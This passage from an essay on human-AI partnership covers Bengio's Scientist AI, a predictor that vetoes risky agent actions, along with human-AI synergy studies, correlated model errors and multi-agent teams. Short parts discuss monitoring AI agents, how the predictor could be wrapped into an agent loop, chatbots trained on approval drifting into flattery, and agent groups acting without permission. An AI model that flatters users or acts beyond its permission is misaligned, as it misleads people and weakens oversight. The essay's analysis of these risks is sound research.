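The sum includes every theory, weighted by its probability given the data. Suppose the medical researcher's agent wants to email patient records to an outside statistician. There is a 90 per cent probability that the address is correct, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. There is a 10 per cent probability that the address belongs to a stranger, in which case the chance of harm is 30 per cent. The overall chance of harm is about 3.1 per cent. If the hospital accepts at most 1 per cent, the system blocks the email. A system that relied only on its most probable theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent and allowed the email.

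Training has to keep an AI from acquiring goals. Developers often train chatbots on whether people like their answers, which can reward flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, instead requires developers to train the predictor to explain a fixed body of data. They must never select a version because of what happens when people use its predictions.

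A prediction can still change the event it describes. If the system forecasts that a candidate will lose, her supporters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything else, so that it could not make a forecast come true by publishing it.

They also claim that Scientist AI would become safer as developers gave it more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. The full guarantee holds only with unlimited computing power. Any real system would approximate the solution, and its error could be small on average but large in the rare situations where a hospital most needs the warning.

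Apart from checking agents, a system of this kind could still help scientists form hypotheses and help researchers build more powerful AI safely. It also answers part of Gwern's argument that an AI learns better if it can act. In the example of the drug that starts to work at an unknown dose, Scientist AI could calculate that a test at 500 milligrams would halve the possibilities. A laboratory would run that test, report the result and ask for the next dose, and would still need only ten tests. This doesn't answer Gwern's point about speed, because the process would still have to wait for the laboratory's staff. The staff and Scientist AI would also form a coupled system, since each result would shape the next question, but people could use the machine's knowledge as closely as they liked while staying separate from a machine's goals.

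Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask it how to achieve something, act on its answer, report the result and ask again, and ordinary software could run that loop without a person. The design reduces the risk that an AI develops goals by accident, but only security and law can stop people from adding them on purpose. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

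Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began work on Scientist AI in 2025 (Booth, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case, with separate arguments for the accuracy of the predictions and for the safety of using them. That is progress on the theory, but there seems to be no public Scientist AI for outsiders to test. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he hopes eventually to use the same foundation to design safe agents, so the aim is not necessarily a world without agents.

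### The price of distance

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI at a distance has drawbacks. They suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on what AI systems may own. They accept that such measures would often sacrifice value, and that the more value they sacrificed, the harder companies would try to get round them. The measures would also work poorly if only some countries adopted them. Suppose one country restricts AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while another of equal size does not and grows by 4 per cent. After 35 years the second economy is almost twice as large, so the stronger country is the one whose people have given up more influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

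It may already be too late to keep AI out of some settings. Kulveit and colleagues expect that parts of culture may come to require AI, much as most people cannot use the legal system without a lawyer. A patient whose hospital, insurer and employer all use AI cannot avoid it just by not using it personally.

People also learn to judge a technology partly by using it. Societies have gradually grown wiser about spam and social media, and Kulveit and colleagues call this learned caution "cultural antibodies". A medical researcher who had never used the search model would have little idea which papers it tends to miss. Defenders of separability need people who can judge AI from outside, but the best judges may be those who have worked closely with it. However, people learn this judgement from use only if they find out when the model was wrong. The researcher would learn more from searching for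 a few papers by hand each month and comparing the results with the model's than from accepting its summaries for a year.

### A working way out

A moderate supporter of symbiosis can accept much of this without giving up close partnership. Chakraborty already asks for a reversible relationship. In biological terms, the partnership would stay facultative, meaning that each partner could live without the other, as clover and its bacteria can. For this, the researcher's hospital needs staff who can still do a literature review, records they can open without the supplier's software, and regular practice at working without the AI, as well as the right to cancel the contract.

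Practice need not cost much. Suppose AI makes the review team three times as fast, and the team works without it one day in twenty. If everyone can still work at the old speed on those days, the average falls from 3 to

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9

which is a loss of about 3 per cent. A hospital can afford that, though a trading firm with thin margins might not.

Supporters can also agree to keep people in roles where the power to refuse matters, such as judge or soldier, even if AI would make fewer mistakes. Scientist AI should appeal to them too, since a predictor that checks other systems' proposals is close to the mutual checking they want from networks. Kulveit and colleagues, in turn, accept part of the case for networks. They suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, and research on how to keep human values and influence within whole systems of people and machines. Supporters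 of symbiosis need only reject the stronger view that close integration is dangerous however people arrange it, which Kulveit and colleagues do not hold.

Being able to stop using AI protects people who depend on it, but does much less to protect people from institutions that no longer need them. A hospital that can work without its AI is in a strong position when the supplier raises the price. Citizens who could live without AI, however, would gain no power over a government that needed neither their taxes nor their service. They would have to rely on votes, courts and constitutional limits, which they have a better chance of strengthening while the government still needs its citizens.

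## Does a person plus an AI do better than the AI alone?

The sceptics and the defenders of separability both expect competition to push people out of work that AI does better without them. How much work that is depends on whether a person still improves a capable AI's results. A person who is much less accurate than the AI can still improve its results if she is right in enough of the cases where it is wrong and can tell which cases those are.

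### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose the medical researcher and her model each judge whether a trial belongs in the review, a question with two possible answers. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by her makes a mistake by the model on the same trial neither more nor less likely. Let *p* be the chance that she is right and *a* the chance that the model is right. When they agree, their shared answer stands. When they disagree, she decides, and *q* is the share of disagreements that she settles correctly. The pair is then right with probability

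*pa* + *q*[*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the bracket is the chance that they disagree. The pair beats the model alone if

*q* > *a*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to 1,000 trials and a researcher who is right about 80 per cent of them.

| Model's accuracy | Only the researcher is right | Only the model is right | *q* needed to beat the model | Pair's accuracy if *q* were 100% |
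|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 trials | 160 trials | 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 80 trials | 180 trials | 69% | 98% |
| 98% | 16 trials | 196 trials | 92% | 99.6% |

The required *q* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right. A researcher who always deferred to the model would settle exactly that share correctly, and the pair would score the same as the model alone, so she has to exceed it to add anything. The required *q* rises as the model improves because a better model is right in a larger share of the disagreements, even though she is as good as before. With the 98 per cent model, she disagrees on 212 trials and is right on only 16 of them. If she correctly overrules the model on 12 of those 16, she can wrongly overrule it at most 11 times if the pair is to beat the model alone.

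The model and the researcher rarely make errors independently, because a badly reported trial is hard for both. Suppose the model is 90 per cent accurate and the researcher is right on only 40 of the 100 trials the model gets wrong, instead of 80. The required *q* then rises from 69 to 78 per cent, and even with perfect decisions the pair would be only 94 per cent accurate.

The formula also explains why an experiment that shows people doing better with AI than without it proves little about what the people contribute. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out that when the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve just by following its advice every time. The only reasons to involve them would then be ethical or legal. To detect synergy, an experiment must also measure how well the AI does alone.

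### Experiments before current models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected experiments that made all three measurements. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

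The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 on this scale but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.23. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored higher than about 74 per cent of people working alone, but higher than only about 41 per cent of the scores from the better of the two. Results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or office.

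The type of task made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone, but when people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 higher. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

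Relative skill mattered even more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with the same 73 per cent accuracy for several tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

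If we treat both tasks as two-option questions with independent errors, the formula gives a rough estimate of how often people settled the disagreements correctly. With the hotel reviews they were right about 60 per cent of the time and needed 69 per cent to beat the AI. With the birds they were right about 86 per cent of the time and needed only 61 per cent to beat their own unaided score. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, progress in AI hurts the pair both by raising the required *q* and by moving more tasks into the range where people are poor judges of who is right.

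*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* warns that these experiments mostly tested systems that sort things into categories, and that they predate today's leading language models. A model that can explain itself, answer objections and revise its work might make a better partner, but it might also leave people with less to correct.

### Do language models change the result?

In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own. Physicians who copied its answers would have gained far more, so the physicians did not learn when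 to defer to a more accurate model just by having access to it.

That was one small trial with one model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their survey for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found and read the experiments and extracted the numbers, and the survey updates automatically as new papers appear. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier survey. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall in the 2024 survey was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference doesn't show that teamwork has become worse.

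Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so most researchers are still measuring whether AI helps people, which is predictable, rather than whether people help AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The survey includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably older than those its own agents run on. Those agents could also misread a paper. A second AI from another developer checked 30 papers at each stage and found no wrong figures in the extracted data, but the human checks were small and done by the researchers themselves.

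*AutoAnalysis* reports one encouraging result for advocates of partnership. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the job had better results, measured against both the person alone and whichever of the two did better alone. In 2024 only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The new result is still only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

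Another possible explanation for the poor results is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 survey. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. The combination scored 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI alone when people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, but 0.31 below when they received explanations without feedback.

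The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive, and feedback reveals the error. But the positive figure rests on 24 comparisons, its margin of error includes zero, and no experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues also looked at three experiments that recorded every answer, and found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals. Learning to do so would remove most of the loss. To do better than the AI alone, people would also have to learn where it goes wrong.

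### Doctors and models in diagnosis

The best evidence for combining people with language models comes from a study that merged their answers after they had worked separately. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to each list the five most likely diagnoses for every case. Software matched different names for the same disease and then combined the lists.

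A diagnosis received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Each list carried a weight based on how accurate its source had been on other cases. Suppose a doctor and a model have equal weights. The doctor lists gout first and an infected joint second, while the model lists the infected joint first and arthritis second. The infected joint gets 1.5 points, gout 1 and arthritis 0.5, so the combined list puts the infected joint first even though the doctor ranked it second.

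Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five together beat 85 per cent of physicians. Yet adding a single physician's list of diagnoses improved every model's results, and adding more physicians improved them further. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians included it 55 to 65 per cent of the time. The models often made the same mistakes as each other, while physicians tended to make different ones from the models.

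When a doctor and a model make different mistakes, combining their answers helps more if there are many possible answers. If there are only two options and both are wrong, they must give the same wrong answer. But when there are thousands of possible diseases, their wrong answers will usually differ, so an answer they agree on is much more likely to be correct. This partly explains how a fixed formula could produce a gain without doctors having to decide when to defer.

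When a question has only two possible answers, a fixed formula for combining one doctor's answer with one model's cannot be more accurate than the better of the two, because whichever has more weight wins every disagreement. Adding more doctors can change that. Suppose each doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, so the odds in favour of a doctor's answer are 4 to 1, and all errors are independent. If two doctors agree, the odds in favour of their answer are 16 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Overruling that model whenever both doctors disagree with it raises accuracy to 92.8 per cent. For a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the odds are 49 to 1, so overruling it takes three doctors who agree, and this raises accuracy only to about 98.2 per cent. Getting three doctors' opinions on each of 1,000 cases would therefore prevent two or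 three errors. That might be worth paying for in cancer diagnosis, but probably not in sorting papers for a review.

Zöller and colleagues found the same trend, since the doctors helped the best model least. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and each missed the correct diagnosis in at least a third of the cases, so doctors had plenty to add. Zöller and colleagues also caution that the platform may have chosen cases for their educational value, and that the gains in ordinary practice would probably be smaller. The study is good evidence that human knowledge can complement a model's, but it doesn't show that doctors would gain as much by talking to a model.

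### Ideas, searches and research papers

Open-ended work leaves more room for a division of labour. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) tested this with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing which group it came from.

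| Group | Average quality compared with a person alone (standard deviations) | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Adding a second person to one with AI raised the average by almost nothing, though pairs with AI produced more outstanding proposals than any other group. Their lead over individuals with AI is only suggestive, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. The experiment also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that people did better with AI than without it, but not whether they did better than the AI would have alone. That comparison is especially important because many participants kept more than three-quarters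 of the AI's text in their proposals.

One result concerns how well people judge the AI's output. Participants came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so only about 37 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 20 per cent. The final proposals were still better with AI because the ideas themselves were so much better. But the poorer choices are a bad sign if people's value lies increasingly in choosing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a flattering AI may have made people too fond of their first ideas, or that people understand an idea less deeply when they did not develop it themselves.

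*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) did test more recent models without people. In its creative search task, groups of people and AI averaged 87.8, compared with 65.3 for groups of only Gemini 2.5 Flash, 64.1 for groups of only GPT 5.1, and 72.8 for groups that combined the two models. Combining the models therefore added about 8 points, and including people added another 15. Individual scores varied so widely that the 15-point gap between the human-AI groups and the two-model groups is a small to medium effect. The task was also a game with a numerical score, which is very different from professional work.

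AI research is closer to the work that sceptics expect machines to take over. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

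Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their money.

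The agents had an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended accepting either paper. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This suggests a specific and fairly small job for a person. Someone could have told an agent on the first day that its test was too weak to justify giving up the idea.

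Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a researcher working with an agent does better than the agent alone, since no group combined the two. They studied only two papers. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which reads papers for *AutoAnalysis*, so the result applies to the agents of summer 2026 and may not last.

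### Why some combinations succeed

These studies suggest that a person can improve on the AI's answer only if she knows something the AI does not and someone arranges for that knowledge to affect the answer. The doctors in the study by Zöller and colleagues had such knowledge, and a formula incorporated it into the answer. The physicians in Goh's trial had a much better source of answers available but no reliable way to decide when to use it.

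*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) argues that a team achieves synergy only if people correct the machine's mistakes and the machine corrects theirs. Data from seven clinical studies showed that neither happens automatically, and that a very accurate AI can create a "dominance trap". In terms of the formula, such an AI leaves a person few mistakes to correct and many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

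One solution is to decide in advance who handles which cases. Suppose a model judges 98 per cent of 1,000 trials correctly, including 99.5 per cent of the 900 ordinary ones but only 84.5 per cent of the 100 unusual ones. The researcher gets 79 per cent of the ordinary trials right and 90 per cent of the unusual ones, where her clinical experience helps. If she takes the unusual trials and the model takes the rest, they make about 15 errors, compared with 20 for the model alone. She reads a tenth of the material and never has to settle a disagreement with the model. But if she took 100 trials at random instead, the total would rise to about 38 errors.

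The benefit therefore depends on recognising the unusual trials before anybody has judged them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that teams work out who has done better at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when to collect independent judgements before the two sides communicate. Collecting independent judgements takes little effort but is easy to neglect. If the researcher sees the model's judgement first, she may persuade herself that it is right, and the team loses the disagreement that would have revealed a mistake.

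A person working with a model can also get better at settling disagreements by studying where the model goes wrong, as the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament did with their engines. But chess players see the result of every game, while much professional work doesn't provide such feedback. A doctor may never hear whether a patient she sent home had a disease she missed, and Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A hospital could partly make up for this by regularly giving its staff old cases whose outcome is known.

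### A test for current models

No study described here compares experienced people, a leading model of late 2026, and the two together on work that matters. An experiment that did would randomly assign similar cases to five groups.

| Who answers | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| Person alone | How much the AI helps the person |
| AI alone | The score that any team has to beat |
| Person and AI working together | Whether there is synergy |
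| Person and AI separately, combined by a formula | Whether working together adds anything to pooling |
| AI with a second AI as checker | Whether the checker has to be a person |

The last group matters because an AI may improve after almost any second look. If a second model catches as many mistakes as a doctor does, the doctor has added a check but nothing specifically human. The participants should be professionals who have used the model for months and learned from feedback, since results from a first session with an unfamiliar tool would understate their ability. They should write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, so that researchers can count the disagreements and calculate *q* directly, without assuming that errors are independent. Researchers should also record how long each group takes, because a gain of half a percentage point may not justify doubling the time.

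Gains that small are hard to detect. An experiment would need about 10,800 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 98 and 98.5 per cent accuracy at the usual significance level. Detecting a difference between 90 and 92 per cent would take about 3,200 cases per group. Testing both groups on the same cases would reduce these numbers, but as models improve, a reliable answer will require more cases.

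Testing this in research requires a different version of the experiment, because nobody can score thousands of original papers. Kirgis and colleagues' method would need only one more group, in which an experienced researcher may spend an hour a day redirecting an agent as it works on the same question. Experts would grade all the papers, covering several dozen questions, without knowing which had human help. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show how long any advantage from the researcher's help lasts.

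## Do more models and more sources make answers more reliable?

An extra model makes a network's answers more reliable only if it tends to be right where the others are wrong, and an extra document helps only if it contains something true that the system lacked. A hospital can add a second model to its system far more cheaply than it can hire a second doctor. If models caught one another's mistakes as well as doctors do, adding models and documents would be enough to make the system's answers more reliable.

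### Three models and a vote

Suppose the medical researcher asks three models whether a trial belongs in her review and accepts the majority's answer. Each model errs 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that 6 of each model's 10 percentage points of error come from a cause that makes all three fail together, such as a widely quoted abstract that misreports its own trial. Each model errs as often as before. On the other 94 per cent of trials, each errs independently about 4.3 per cent of the time, and the majority is wrong on about 6.5 per cent of all trials.

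| Number of models | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.0% |

However many such models the researcher adds, the error never falls below 6 per cent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general rule. Let each of *N* models be right with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the average correlation between one model's being right and another's, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The share of models that answer correctly then has variance

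*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

As *N* grows, this shrinks towards *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, not zero. By this measure, *N* correlated models are equivalent to *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.57, so three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only about 1.7.

### How often models share mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent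 for random picks.

Random picking is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers, which is a problem for a hospital that wants to combine the best models on the market. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the overlap between accurate models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right one count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's few apparent mistakes.

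Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another, as the researcher's second model does. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models.

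Similar judgements across models can also lead many institutions to reject the same person. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen its quarter by a separate lottery, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would have got none. The comparison with a lottery exaggerates the problem, since 20 competent recruiters would also agree to reject an unqualified applicant. But an applicant whom the models rank too low for a shared reason gains little by applying elsewhere.

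Combining judges can add almost nothing when their errors overlap. *SLMJury* (2026) tested five small language models at judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, but needed three times as much computation. Larger or more varied models might gain more from being combined, though those in the diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues also shared many of their mistakes.

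### Models that talk to one another

In a vote, each model answers alone. Many networks let models discuss the question first so that a well-reasoned answer can spread, but a confidently stated mistake can spread the same way.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three ways of getting an answer from a group of three agents: voting on their first answers, voting after several rounds of debate, and voting after the same number of rounds in which each agent revised its answer alone. Debate improved little on the first vote. It also led the agents to agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often than revising alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. The medical researcher would therefore have less reason to trust a conclusion that three models all reached after a discussion than one they all reached separately.

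*SLMJury* found that no debating group beat its own strongest member. When agents judge only whether an answer is right or wrong, they have little to exchange except their verdicts, and a confident wrong verdict could lead an agent that had been right to switch. Open-ended questions give them more to discuss, so debate may be more useful for those.

Another worry is that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used software to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is the highest score. Answers from the same model were usually very similar, with an average above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between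 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

The size of this effect is in dispute. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they would look similar even if they expressed different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of them also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected answers from people, so these studies don't show whether models are more alike than human writers are.

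Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 replies compared it to a river. People might do the same, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a network can get some different ideas by varying its prompts. However, models that produce varied metaphors may still make the same factual mistakes.

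### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task among themselves. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this helps. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in all. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent, so it could not do better just by using more computation.

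The teams differed in how their agents communicated. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. In a hybrid team, there was an orchestrator, but the agents could also discuss some things directly.

| Task | Success of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
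|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents scored 0.3 per cent below single agents on average, but they did much better in finance and much worse in planning. A question about a merger, for example, is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations, before an orchestrator combines the findings. In Minecraft, by contrast, making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, craft the wall. One team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already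 see the inventory. It then used much of its budget on messages about work that only one agent needed to do.

In the medical researcher's review, separate agents can search separate databases. But narrowing the question depends on what the first search found, so splitting that task between agents would gain little.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this is right, teams would become less useful on any given task as models improved. The rule is plausible but has modest support. It predicted the direction of the result in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks. But debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. In the strictest statistical check, the link between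 a stronger single agent and a smaller gain from extra agents could also have been due to chance.

Their best-known figures are for how much teams amplified errors: 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. The differences in failure rates are much smaller. Single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks and independent teams 63 per cent, which is 1.2 times as many, while centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

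The order is still informative, because the teams with some form of checking did better than the one without. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for independent ones. But the independent teams were an especially weak design, because the software that joined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote. Their results show what happens when nobody checks the parts, but are little evidence about the effect of pooling separate judgements carefully.

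Mixing different models did not solve the problem. A weak model can lower a team's accuracy by more than its different perspective raises it. In a small test on web searches, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their strongest member.

Advocates of networks can object that the token budgets were small. Each attempt used about 4,800 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or roughly 3,600 English words. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on AI research had far larger budgets. Separate agents may have more to do on a long project, and a company in a hurry may accept a less efficient team that finishes sooner. But the experiments do rule out the claim that more agents are better for every task, even without counting the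 risk that a group of agents will act without permission.

### A debate inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas based part of their case for networks on the finding that reasoning models seem to debate with themselves. That finding comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues collected this working for 8,262 problems and had another AI label passages that resembled a conversation. Even after adjusting for the length of the working, they found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than a comparable ordinary model to ask itself questions and answer them. It also changed perspective, contradicted itself and reconciled opposing views more often, especially on hard problems.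 On one chemistry question, the labelling AI identified five voices in the working, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions.

They then tested whether this conversation improved the answers. Using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of distinct patterns, they found one that appeared with words such as "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They strengthened this pattern while a smaller version of the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Weakening the pattern reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

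This is good evidence that the pattern matters, but weaker evidence that conversation itself helps, because strengthening other conversational patterns picked at random improved results by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening non-conversational ones. Surprise may help mainly by making the model recheck its work, which a person can do without imagining a second speaker.

A training experiment supports the social interpretation more directly. The researchers first taught small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that correctly solved the same problems, then rewarded them for right answers. After 40 steps of reward training, a Qwen model solved 38 per cent of the problems if it had learned from dialogues and 28 per cent if it had learned from monologues. For a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. A Qwen model that skipped the imitation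 stage and was rewarded only for accuracy and correct format developed conversational habits by itself, and eventually caught up with the one that had started from dialogues.

More argument does not always make an answer more reliable. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that a single early correction often went with a right answer, while repeated changes of direction late in the text went with wrong ones. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems contained more unproductive self-reflection than right ones of the same length. An observer therefore cannot take a lot of internal debate as a sign that the answer is right. The self-doubt may not have caused the errors, though, since a model may doubt itself because it is stuck.

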